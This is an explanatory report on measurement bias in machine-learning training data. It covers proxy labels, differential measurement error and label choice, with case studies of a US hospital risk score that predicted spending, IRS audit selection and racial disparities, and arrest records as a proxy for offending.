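# Measurement bias in training data and its effect on model predictions and recommendations

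## What measurement bias is and how it differs from other data problems

In machine learning, measurement bias is systematic error in a model's training data that comes from how people defined, chose, collected or recorded the data. Because the error is systematic, it does not cancel out over many cases. The problem is common because organisations rarely have direct records of what they want to know. For example, a hospital may use bills and diagnosis codes to identify its sickest patients, and a shop may use clicks to infer what its customers like. If such records differ systematically from what they are meant to measure, the model's predictions will be biased, and so will the decisions and recommendations based on them.

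Most of these models come from supervised learning. A developer gathers past cases, each with recorded inputs (the features) and an outcome (the label). For a loan model, the features might be income, occupation and existing debts, and the label might be whether the borrower repaid. A training algorithm then searches for the function of the features that comes closest to the labels, and the developer applies that function to new cases whose outcomes are still unknown. For any combination of features, the trained model gives roughly the average label of the past cases that had those features, and this average is the model's expectation.

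The label is often a stand-in for what the developer wants to know. Social scientists call a recorded quantity used this way a proxy, and what it stands in for a construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this vocabulary into the study of algorithmic fairness, with constructs such as socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and the risk that a defendant will reoffend, none of which can be observed directly. An agency that uses income as a proxy for socioeconomic status assumes that the income on file is correct and that income tracks status, even though status also includes wealth, education and occupation.

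Either assumption can fail without the other. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, the British benefits system, which added up the wages a claimant received over a rolling one-month window. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. Monthly income was a sensible thing to measure, but the system measured it badly. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes the opposite case, in which an employer uses past salary as a proxy for employee quality. The salary figures may be accurate, but they would still carry existing pay gaps between men and women, and between racial groups, into the measure of quality.

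### How error in the label enters a prediction

Write Y for the construct, Y' for the proxy that serves as the label, and X for the features. If training minimises the average squared distance between prediction and label, the best possible function is E[Y'|X], the average recorded label among cases with features X. (For yes/no labels the usual training method leads to the same place, with a probability in the role of the average.) Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, write their estimators in exactly this form. Now Y' is just Y plus the error Y' − Y, and averages add, so

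E[Y'|X] = E[Y|X] + E[Y' − Y|X].

The first term on the right is what the developer wants. The second is the average error in the records for cases with those features, and the model cannot separate the two.

If the second term is zero for every X, as when clerks make random slips in both directions, the errors average out, and with enough data a model trained on the proxy does as well as one trained on the truth. If the term is some other constant, every prediction is off by the same amount. The ranking of people stays the same, but a fixed cut-off will fall in the wrong place. The problem is more serious when the term varies with X, because the model then learns variation in the error as if it were variation in the construct. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, point out that ordinary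 regression on a proxy "implicitly equates" proxy and outcome. They prove for linear regression that when the measurement error correlates with the features, the prediction errors do too.

In a hypothetical example, a health system wants to rank patients by need, defined for simplicity as their number of illnesses, and uses medical spending as the label. The system spends $1,000 per illness in group A but only $700 in group B, say because patients in group B have more trouble getting appointments. Counting each illness as $1,000 of need puts need and spending in the same unit.

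| Patient | Illnesses | Need (Y) | Spending (Y') | Error (Y' − Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Group B | 4 | 4,000 | 2,800 | −1,200 |

Even if a model predicts spending perfectly, it ranks a group A patient with three illnesses above a group B patient with four. If the system offers extra care to everyone with predicted spending of $3,000 or more, group A patients qualify with three illnesses, but group B patients qualify only with five. The error also grows with need, from $300 for a group B patient with one illness to $3,000 for one with ten. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025) describes an algorithm that used spending as its label for need in this way to select American patients for a care programme.

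The ranking is wrong because spending per illness differs between the groups, not because of the shortfall itself. If the system had spent $700 per illness on everyone, the patient with four illnesses would have ranked first. The ranking also depends on which features the model uses. If its only feature were the number of illnesses, and the two groups were equally common at every number, it would predict $850 per illness for everyone and rank them correctly. The gap between A and B affects the ranking through features that carry information about the group. Group membership doesn't have to be one of them, since a feature such as last year's spending gets weight partly because it correlates with the error.

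### Three routes to the error

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) defines measurement bias in a way that covers all of these cases. It identifies seven sources of harm between data collection and a model's deployment. Measurement bias is the one that arises in "choosing, collecting, or computing features and labels". In their account, a proxy becomes a problem when it reflects the construct poorly or when its values are generated differently for different groups, and they describe three ways this happens.

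Measurement bias can arise when the method of measurement varies between groups. Suppose a company counts factory workers' mistakes as a proxy for the quality of their work, but inspects every second item at one site and every fourth item at another. If workers at each site make twenty mistakes a week, the company will record about ten at the first site and five at the second. If it then sends more inspectors to the first site because the record there is worse, the recorded gap will widen, and the new data will seem to confirm that workers there make more mistakes.

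The size or direction of measurement error can also vary between groups, which is called differential measurement error. Medical datasets often use "diagnosed with a condition" as a proxy for "has the condition", but doctors miss some conditions more often in some groups. Suresh and Guttag mention gender and racial disparities in diagnoses that depend on assessing pain. Jacobs and Wallach use height as an example. If someone measures a person's height many times with an accurate ruler, the errors average out to zero. On dating websites, both men and women exaggerate their height, but men do it more often and by more, so subtracting the average exaggeration from everyone's reported height would still leave men's heights too high on average.

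Finally, measurement bias can arise when a proxy oversimplifies the construct it stands for. A college that wants to admit students who will succeed may predict their grade average, which leaves out other signs of success that are more common in some parts of the population. This kind of bias can be the hardest to notice, because every grade may be correct even though the label misses much of what the college meant by success.

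The line between method and accuracy is not sharp (lax inspection is a difference in method that shows up as a difference in accuracy). Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, divide the ground differently, at least for labels. They speak of a construct gap when the label records something other than the construct, of label measurement bias when it records the right thing with errors that differ between groups, and of human labelling bias when the people who supply the labels systematically disfavour a group. Their formal definition says that label bias exists if the chance that label and construct agree differs between a group G = g and everyone else:

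P(Y' = Y|G = g) ≠ P(Y' = Y|G ≠ g).

This formula misses a case that surely ought to count as bias. If raters wrongly mark up a tenth of the men and wrongly mark down a tenth of the women, label and construct agree equally often in both groups, so the formula shows no bias. The average error, E[Y' − Y|X], does differ between the groups because it keeps the sign of each error. Li and colleagues add that nobody can establish label bias from a dataset alone, because it exists only in relation to the construct someone has in mind. This is true under either definition.

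Features can be mismeasured in the same ways as labels. Suresh and Guttag describe dataset creation as a few operations. One draws a sample from the population, another turns the true features X into recorded features X', and another turns the true outcome Y into the label Y'. The developer wants to learn how Y depends on X but instead learns how Y' depends on X'. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) stress in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that both features and outcomes are usually measured imperfectly in health data.

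Random noise, however, does more harm in features than in labels. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the framework with six sources of harm, state that purely random noise does no lasting damage given enough data, but this is true only of noise in labels. Noise in a feature obscures its relation to the outcome, and in regression it will at best shrink the estimated effect, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

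### Why more data cures some problems and not others

In the 2019 version, Suresh and Guttag use a hypothetical example to show why these distinctions matter. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more images of women until the two sexes are equally common, and performance on women improves. Her colleague is building a model that predicts the suitability of job candidates from ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. His model rates women as suitable much less often than men, so he also collects many more examples of women, but the model's behavior doesn't change.

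The smile images were labeled correctly, but there were too few of them. The hiring data had a different problem. It used human ratings in place of actual qualification, and the raters had marked women down. Each new batch of ratings came from the same process and had the same bias. In terms of the decomposition, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of E[Y'|X], which still includes the error term.

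The two examples are hypothetical, but Li and colleagues tested the idea with simulations and real data. They studied active learning, in which an algorithm picks the cases most worth labelling next. When the labels were biased, collecting more of them could make the model more biased, and comparing performance between groups could identify the wrong group as disadvantaged. The 2021 version of the framework replaces the smile detector with a heart-attack detector that lacks examples of women. This is arguably a less clean contrast, because a heart attack is recorded only if a doctor recognises it, so some of the women's labels may be wrong as well as scarce.

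The smile detector suffered from representation bias, which means that the data has too few examples of some group or situation, even if each example is correct. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, is a real example. About 45% of its images come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and Suresh and Guttag cite a finding that a classifier trained on it does worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the pictures come from Pakistan or India. Better sampling is the remedy, but it helps only if the measurements themselves are acceptable, and a developer who has not examined the labels cannot assume that they are. Ordinary testing will not reveal flawed labels, because the test cases have the same flaw as the training cases. This may be part of why Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, describe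 predicting mismeasured proxies as harder to detect than other mechanisms of bias.

Historical bias arises when accurate data reflect a pattern in the world that people do not want a model to reproduce. In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched the facts. Whether it should return that share is a question of values. In this case the error term in the decomposition is zero, and people object to E[Y|X] itself. More accurate measurement does not reduce historical bias, although Suresh and Guttag suggest that deliberate over- or under-sampling might.

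The same data can fall under either heading, depending on what it is used to measure. In the example above, Group B's lower spending is an accurate record of money spent but an inaccurate record of need. A finance office can use it to forecast next year's bills without any measurement problem, but a clinic that uses it to find the sickest patients has a serious one. An injustice such as unequal access to care often becomes measurement bias this way, when someone reuses an accurate record of one thing as a proxy for another.

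Omitted-variable bias involves no false records either. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the exclusion of an important variable from the model. If a lender's data lack income, the model may give more weight to postcode as a proxy for it. Adding the missing column solves that problem but not label bias, because it brings the predictions closer to Y', which may or may not bring them closer to Y. Still, Mikhaeil and colleagues observe that the two are mathematically similar. In both cases, the weights on the recorded features absorb an omitted factor correlated with those features, either a missing cause of the outcome or the error in measuring the outcome.

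Real datasets can have several of these faults at once. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) simulates a population in which each fault can be adjusted separately. One set of parameters shifts the true variables (historical bias), and another distorts their proxies (measurement bias). Sampling fewer members of a group produces representation bias, and deleting a relevant feature from the training set produces omitted-variable bias. A researcher can set any of these to zero or combine several. Faults in real data can't be adjusted this way, and a hiring dataset with few women and harsh ratings of those women will need both more examples and better ratings.

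### Differences in terminology

Researchers do not agree on what to call these problems. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, use "measurement bias" only for features, such as "days worked in the past three years" as a proxy for job stability, which counts against women who took maternity leave. They call error in the outcome "label bias", as when a loan officer turns down applicants because of their ethnicity. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) also uses "label bias" for an imperfectly observed outcome, but treats it as a form of measurement error and contrasts it with sample bias. Barr and colleagues use "measurement selection bias" for features, and note that a technical report on AI bias from the standards bodies ISO and IEC groups sampling and representation bias together as "selection bias".

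This report follows Suresh and Guttag's usage. Measurement bias is systematic error in features or labels, and label bias is the part of that error in the labels, whether or not the error differs between groups.

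## How the choice of what to predict changes who is selected

The earlier example of patients ranked by spending has a real counterpart. Many American health systems run care-management programmes for people with complex illnesses that offer dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help with coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, software of this kind scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used products. Outside researchers usually see only a product's scores, but this team also had its inputs, its label and the patients' later medical records, so they could trace the source of the bias.

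### A health score that predicts spending

The data covered insured primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. For each patient, the algorithm predicted total medical spending in a given year from the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and detailed costs but not race. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

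At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. Based on earlier clinical studies, the gap in blood pressure alone implies a 7.6% difference in mortality, and the gap in blood sugar alone implies a 30% difference.

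To see what this meant for enrolment, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known figure, but it is probably higher than any working model could achieve, because the swap relied on information about illnesses that the hospital would learn of only later.

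The algorithm was good at predicting its label, cost. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The model would have passed a check against spending, and the bias appeared only when the researchers checked the same scores against patients' health.

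This happened because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific illnesses. A simple comparison of spending would have hidden this, because Black patients in the sample had more illnesses (1.9 against 1.2) and so cost more on average ($8,442 against $7,540). In terms of the earlier decomposition, the model estimated E[Y'|X] well, but the error term was lower for Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health".

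Everyone had insurance, so insurance cannot explain the shortfall. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that come with poverty, such as transport, inflexible jobs and childcare, and to the relationship between Black patients and the health system. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to White doctors. Spending fits this account. Black patients generated lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one might expect when people get treatment late.

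### One set of patients, three labels

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data. All three used the same method and left out race, and differed only in the label. One predicted total spending, one avoidable spending (on emergency visits and hospital stays), and one how many chronic illnesses would flare up during the year. The team trained the models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

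| Label | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the label it was trained to predict, but none did badly on the others. Across the models, no outcome column varies by more than 4.4 percentage points, while the Black share of the group nearly doubles. A developer who compared the models on accuracy could easily have treated the choice of label as a technical detail.

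The models do differ meaningfully in accuracy, though. The illness model's top group accounted for 41% more of the hospital's active chronic illness than the spending model's top group. A hospital that switched from predicting total spending to predicting illness would capture 18.2% of avoidable spending instead of 18.7%, so it would give up very little on the costs the programme is best placed to reduce.

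### What doctors and the manufacturer did about it

Doctors corrected the score very little, although they saw more information and had a say over enrolment. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen patients at random within each score band, keeping each band's actual enrolment rate, the figure would have been 18.3%. By the researchers' test, that difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health overall, regardless of score, would have given 29.2%.

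The enrolled patients were also no sicker than randomly selected patients would have been. They accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.4% for random selection within bands and 6.4% for selection by predicted health. Eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected who enrolled, so the doctors' decisions don't fully explain this result. Still, it gives little support to the idea that a human decision at the end will make up for a badly chosen label.

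After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the same patients, features and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health and bias was measured by counting illnesses. Still, the result shows that a developer can reduce bias substantially without any new fairness technique. When the article appeared, the researchers were working with the company, unpaid, on a version for general release.

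### Who gets a tax audit

The labels available to the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), look much more alike than spending and illness do, because each is an amount of money that a taxpayer got wrong. An audit may find unreported income or a credit that the taxpayer didn't qualify for. Many audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports working people on low and middle incomes. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax a person owes, the government pays them the difference. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 for a family with three or more children.

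In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though it doesn't take race into account. The team, which included economists from the IRS and the Treasury, used about 148 million returns for tax year 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000.

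Since tax returns do not record race, Elzayn and colleagues estimated it from a taxpayer's first name (F), surname (S) and neighbourhood (G). Mortgage applications and census data show how common each name is, and each neighbourhood of residence, among Black and non-Black people. If the three clues are independent within each racial group, Bayes' rule says that

Pr(Black|F, S, G) is proportional to Pr(F|Black) × Pr(S|Black) × Pr(G|Black) × Pr(Black).

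Independence is a strong assumption, and the researchers think it probably fails. They also want to estimate D, the true difference in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers, but the method gives only a probability b that each taxpayer is Black. They therefore calculated two estimates that err in opposite directions. Here, A = 1 if the IRS audits a taxpayer, and B = 1 if the taxpayer is Black.

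The lower estimate uses b as a weight, so that someone with b = 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This blurs the two groups together. If the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same b, the estimate is too small:

lower estimate = D − E[Cov(A, B|b)] / Var(B).

The upper estimate is the slope from a regression of A on b. It is too large if, among people of the same race, those with a higher b get more audits for some other reason, such as living in a poorer area:

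upper estimate = D + E[Cov(A, b|B)] / Var(b).

If both covariances are positive, the true gap in audit rates lies between the two estimates. The team tested this condition by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where voters had stated their race, and found that both covariances were positive. Under the lower estimate, the audit rate is 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. Under the upper estimate, the gap is 1.34 points. Results for other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

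In the authors' preferred breakdown, about 70% of the gap arises because the IRS audits Black EITC claimants more often than non-Black claimants, although other reasonable calculations give 32% to 83%. Only about a fifth arises because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often and the IRS audits claimants more often. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of non-Black claimants. Software selects most of these returns without human review, and the IRS conducts nearly all the audits by post.

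### Which dollars count

To learn why the software selects more Black claimants, the researchers had to know how much tax people had underreported, including people the IRS would not normally audit. Ordinary audits can't provide this information because they have selective labels, meaning the outcome is known only for cases an earlier decision picked out. But the IRS also runs a research programme that audits a random sample of returns almost line by line. The team used 71,878 of these audits from 2010 to 2014 and simulated different selection rules on the EITC claimants in that sample.

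The rules differed in which dollars they counted. Suppose one claimant underpays by $20,000 because she hides business income, and $3,000 of that is a credit she should not have received. Another claims $6,000 in credits for his nephew, who lived elsewhere. A rule that targets all underreported tax ranks the business owner first, while a rule that targets overclaimed credits ranks the uncle first.

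For each target, the team simulated an ideal rule based on the true amounts and a realistic one based on amounts predicted from information the IRS has before an audit. The table shows the lower estimates when each rule selects 1.45% of claimants, the actual rate in 2014.

| Target of selection | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, non-Black claimants | Average underreported tax per return |
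|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| All underreported tax, true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Overclaimed credits, true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

Rules that count all underreported tax select non-Black claimants more often, but rules that count only credits select Black claimants more often. The realistic rule for credits also comes close to what the IRS did, which is good evidence about what the agency was trying to predict, although the details of its software are confidential.

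The reversal happens because the two groups tend to make different errors. Auditors found a wrongly claimed dependant on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of non-Black claimants'. The authors suggest that family structure partly explains this, since fewer Black parents are married and the rules often stop someone from claiming an unmarried partner's child. Large amounts of hidden business income were more common among non-Black claimants. Because a credit has a maximum value and hidden income does not, nearly all of the largest underpayments involve business income.

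The 2025 article explains the disparity differently from the first version of the study. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, summarized the working paper in *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023), which emphasized the choice between predicting whether a return contains any error of at least $100 and predicting the size of the error. Looking for any error led to more audits of Black taxpayers, and looking for large errors led to fewer. The summary mentioned the focus on credits as another possible cause. In the 2025 article, Elzayn and colleagues find that the choice between the two predictions has no consistent effect. Predicting any error raises the disparity when the target is all underreported tax but lowers it when the target is overclaimed credits. Since the IRS targets credits, this choice can't explain the disparity, and the article's main explanation is the focus on overclaimed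 credits rather than all underreported tax.

Whether a model predicts the chance of an error or its amount still affects how audits are distributed by income. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) used the same random audits to study taxpayers in general. Models that predicted the amount of underreported tax, instead of the chance of an error above $200, moved audits substantially towards people with high incomes and found more money.

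One argument against switching the prediction from credits to all underreported tax is cost. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370 in examiner time, while an audit of any other EITC return costs about $23. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the switch would raise the share of the expensive returns from 3% to 93%. On those figures, the average audit would cost about ten times as much, while the average underreported tax in the table would less than double. The extra tax found would still far exceed the extra cost, but an agency that judged audits by return per dollar spent would prefer the cheaper ones. When Black and colleagues optimised for return on investment, audits were concentrated almost entirely on people with lower incomes.

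### Wrong proxy or disputed goal?

One could object that none of this is measurement bias, because the hospital's bills were accurate and the IRS's figures for overclaimed credits were roughly accurate. An insurer may want to know what its customers will cost, and a legislature may want the tax agency to police credit claims. If the label measures what they want to predict, critics may dislike the goal but cannot call the label a mistake.

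The objection is right about some uses. An insurer that predicts spending to forecast its bills, like the finance office mentioned earlier, has no measurement problem. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call the choice of cost "reasonable", partly because care programmes are meant to save money. They also note that the Society of Actuaries judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

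Nor can the racial make-up of the selected group settle the matter. Obermeyer and colleagues define label choice bias by comparing the Black share of the high-risk group under two labels. If R and R' are the scores from models trained on each label, and t is the cut-off, there is no such bias when

Pr(Black|R > t) = Pr(Black|R' > t).

If this equation fails, the choice of label matters to the groups, but we can't tell from the failure alone which label is wrong, or whether either is.

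A better test is to state the goal without mentioning the label, then ask whether someone with that goal would accept the label's errors. The health programme's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs. Someone with that goal would not knowingly pass over a patient with five illnesses for one with four because the second had easier access to specialists. Total spending is therefore the wrong proxy, and the manufacturer's willingness to help replace it suggests that the company largely agreed.

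Total spending is a poor choice of label even if the programme's purpose is to save money. According to the evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues review, these programmes work by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on things like primary care. The insurer therefore needs to predict avoidable spending. The model trained on that label captured 21.5% of avoidable spending, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total spending, and the Black share of its top group was 21.0% instead of 14.1%.

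The remaining disagreement is about goals. A programme that aims to prevent expensive emergencies will select somewhat different patients from one that aims to help the sickest people (21.0% and 26.7% Black, respectively), and data cannot settle which aim is better. Both also assume that the patients with the highest avoidable costs, or the greatest need, will benefit most. If that is false, both labels are poor proxies for how much each patient would gain, which is what should guide selection.

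The tax case is harder because the right label depends on the goal of the audits. Government documents describe the IRS's main programme for selecting EITC audits as a way to find people who do not qualify for refundable credits. Overclaimed credits are the right label for that goal. But if the goal is to recover as much unpaid tax as possible, they are a poor proxy because they leave out most of the money in the largest cases. Elzayn and colleagues call the focus on credits a "policy decision", which seems right as long as someone has deliberately chosen it.

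There are serious reasons for this choice. The IRS estimates that between 42% and 49% of returns claiming the EITC from 2006 to 2008 did so incorrectly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* (2023). Audits of these claims are quick, and most take place before the government pays the refund, so it doesn't have to recover the money afterwards. More recently, Cohn's *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (2026) reports that improper payments on refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion.

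But the audits fall on people who can least afford a frozen refund. Some respond badly or not at all and lose credits they were entitled to, and even people cleared by an audit seem less likely to claim again. It is also unclear how far Congress wants the current balance of audits. Heavy auditing of the EITC dates to a 1997 bargain between House Republicans and the Clinton administration, but Elzayn and colleagues note that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize credits over other kinds of underreporting.

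Even someone who fully supports policing credits should object to part of the disparity, because that goal does not account for all of it. If the IRS had known exactly who overclaimed credits and by how much, the gap between Black and non-Black claimants would have been 1.08 percentage points instead of the actual 1.96. The simulated model that had to predict overclaims produced a gap of 1.75 points, which suggests that much of the excess comes from prediction errors that differ by race.

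Some of these errors start in the records. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a claimant is related to a child. For children on Black claimants' returns, the father's details were missing in 53.6% of cases, compared with 36.9% for other claimants, while mothers' details were missing about equally often. It is therefore harder for the IRS to verify that a Black claimant is a child's father, even when he is. The agency's own risk measure for wrongly claimed children also wrongly flagged Black claimants more often and missed fewer of their real errors. This is measurement bias in the features, and it would be a problem whichever goal the agency had chosen.

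Ordinary postal audits can also mislabel taxpayers. If a taxpayer doesn't reply, the IRS generally disallows the credit, so its records show an error whether or not the person qualified. Elzayn and colleagues note that failure to reply is more common among Black taxpayers. A model trained on those results would partly predict who fails to reply, which is one reason to prefer the random audits. Random audits can also miss underreporting, though, mainly at the top of the income range.

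### What the IRS has changed

The IRS has acted on both the goal and the measurements. In May 2023 its commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate Finance Committee's chairman that early internal findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might face more audits than their share of the population would suggest. The agency was considering whether to select for broader tax issues instead of EITC overclaims. That September the IRS (2023) announced a change of priorities. In the next fiscal year it would substantially reduce postal audits focused on refundable credits and move resources towards wealthy individuals, large partnerships and corporations.

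According to the same letter, the agency had corrected how its risk scores used information about where children live, and its tests suggested that the new scores would find more money per audit while reducing the disparity. Internal research described by the Congressional Research Service had found that the IRS modelled children's residence and relationships imperfectly, which seemed to raise the audit risk of Black claimants. The IRS also began pilots of two other selection methods and promised to publish the results. KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates* reported that, a little over a year after taking office, Werfel said the agency had acted to "dramatically reduce" the number of these audits.

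The broader pattern seems to have persisted. Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reports that audits still focus overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers, and that middle-income taxpayers are the least likely to face one. This doesn't show whether the racial gap has narrowed, because that gap arose mainly among people claiming the same credit. The IRS also has less capacity to change course. According to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (2026), it had almost 10,000 fewer audit and collection staff in January 2026 than in fiscal 2024, and its audit revenue fell by 35% in fiscal 2025. Audits of business income need more time and expertise than letters about dependants, so a shortage of examiners makes it harder for the IRS to stop relying on audits by letter.

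## How records of the same facts differ between groups

A better label removed most of the bias in the hospital's software, but the tax agency also had faulty records, such as birth certificates with no father's name. Faulty records can make a model's predictions wrong even when it is trained to predict exactly what an organisation wants to know. Police, doctors and lenders keep fuller and more accurate records on some people than on others, and lenders have no record of how refused applicants would have repaid.

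Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, list five ways in which labels can go wrong when a model supports a human decision.

| Source of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label differs systematically from the construct | Someone reoffends, but police never make an arrest |
| Intervention effects | The past decision changed the outcome | A family gets support, which prevents the neglect that staff feared |
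| Selective labels | The outcome is unknown for some people | Nobody knows whether a defendant held in jail would have reoffended |
| Selection bias | Past decisions favoured some kinds of people, so the data over-represent them | Judges released few defendants of one kind, so there is little data on how such people behave after release |
| Confounding | The decision-maker used information that is missing from the data and also bears on the outcome | A social worker acts on something a caller said by phone |

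If a decision cannot affect the outcome, as when a model estimates the nutritional content of food, only measurement error can arise. All five can arise in decisions about bail, loans and medical treatment, because these decisions do affect the outcome.

For a yes/no label, measurement error comes down to two rates. Let α be the share of true negatives that someone records as positive, and β the share of true positives that someone records as negative. Then

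Pr(Y' = 1|X) = (1 − β) × Pr(Y = 1|X) + α × Pr(Y = 0|X).

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues build a correction method on an equation of this form in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023). A model trained on the records still ranks people correctly if α and β are the same for everyone and add up to less than 1, but it may not if β is higher in one group.

### Arrest as a record of offending

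American courts and parole boards increasingly use software that estimates how likely a person is to be arrested again after release. The courts and boards want to know whether the person will commit another crime, but many crimes never lead to an arrest. Here β is the share of crimes that don't lead to an arrest, and α reflects wrongful arrests.

Police have a lot of discretion over whom to stop for drug and traffic offences, so researchers who test this software often count only arrests for violent crime. Officers have less freedom to overlook violent crime, and the racial mix of people arrested for it roughly matches the mix victims describe in surveys. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined whether these arrests are a reliable measure of offending, using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded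 between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or White.

| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |
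| All | 3,479,346 | 56% | 42% |

Police arrested a smaller share of Black offenders than of White offenders for every type of crime. Most of the gap came from differences between places. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Police in each area arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but the overall gap was 15 percentage points. Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and 5% of those with a White offender. Detroit had a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

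Location explained only some of the gap, because arrest rates also differed by race within individual police agencies and were usually higher for White offenders. When Fogliato and colleagues used regression to adjust for the circumstances of each crime, the estimated effect of the offender's race depended on which crimes they included. When the victim was White, White offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to be arrested, but this difference was smaller or reversed when the victim was Black. A developer therefore can't correct arrest data with a single factor for each race.

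The study offers two main explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving the less serious violent crimes against Black victims, and residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Agencies may also record incidents differently, and some jurisdictions require an arrest in domestic violence cases. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

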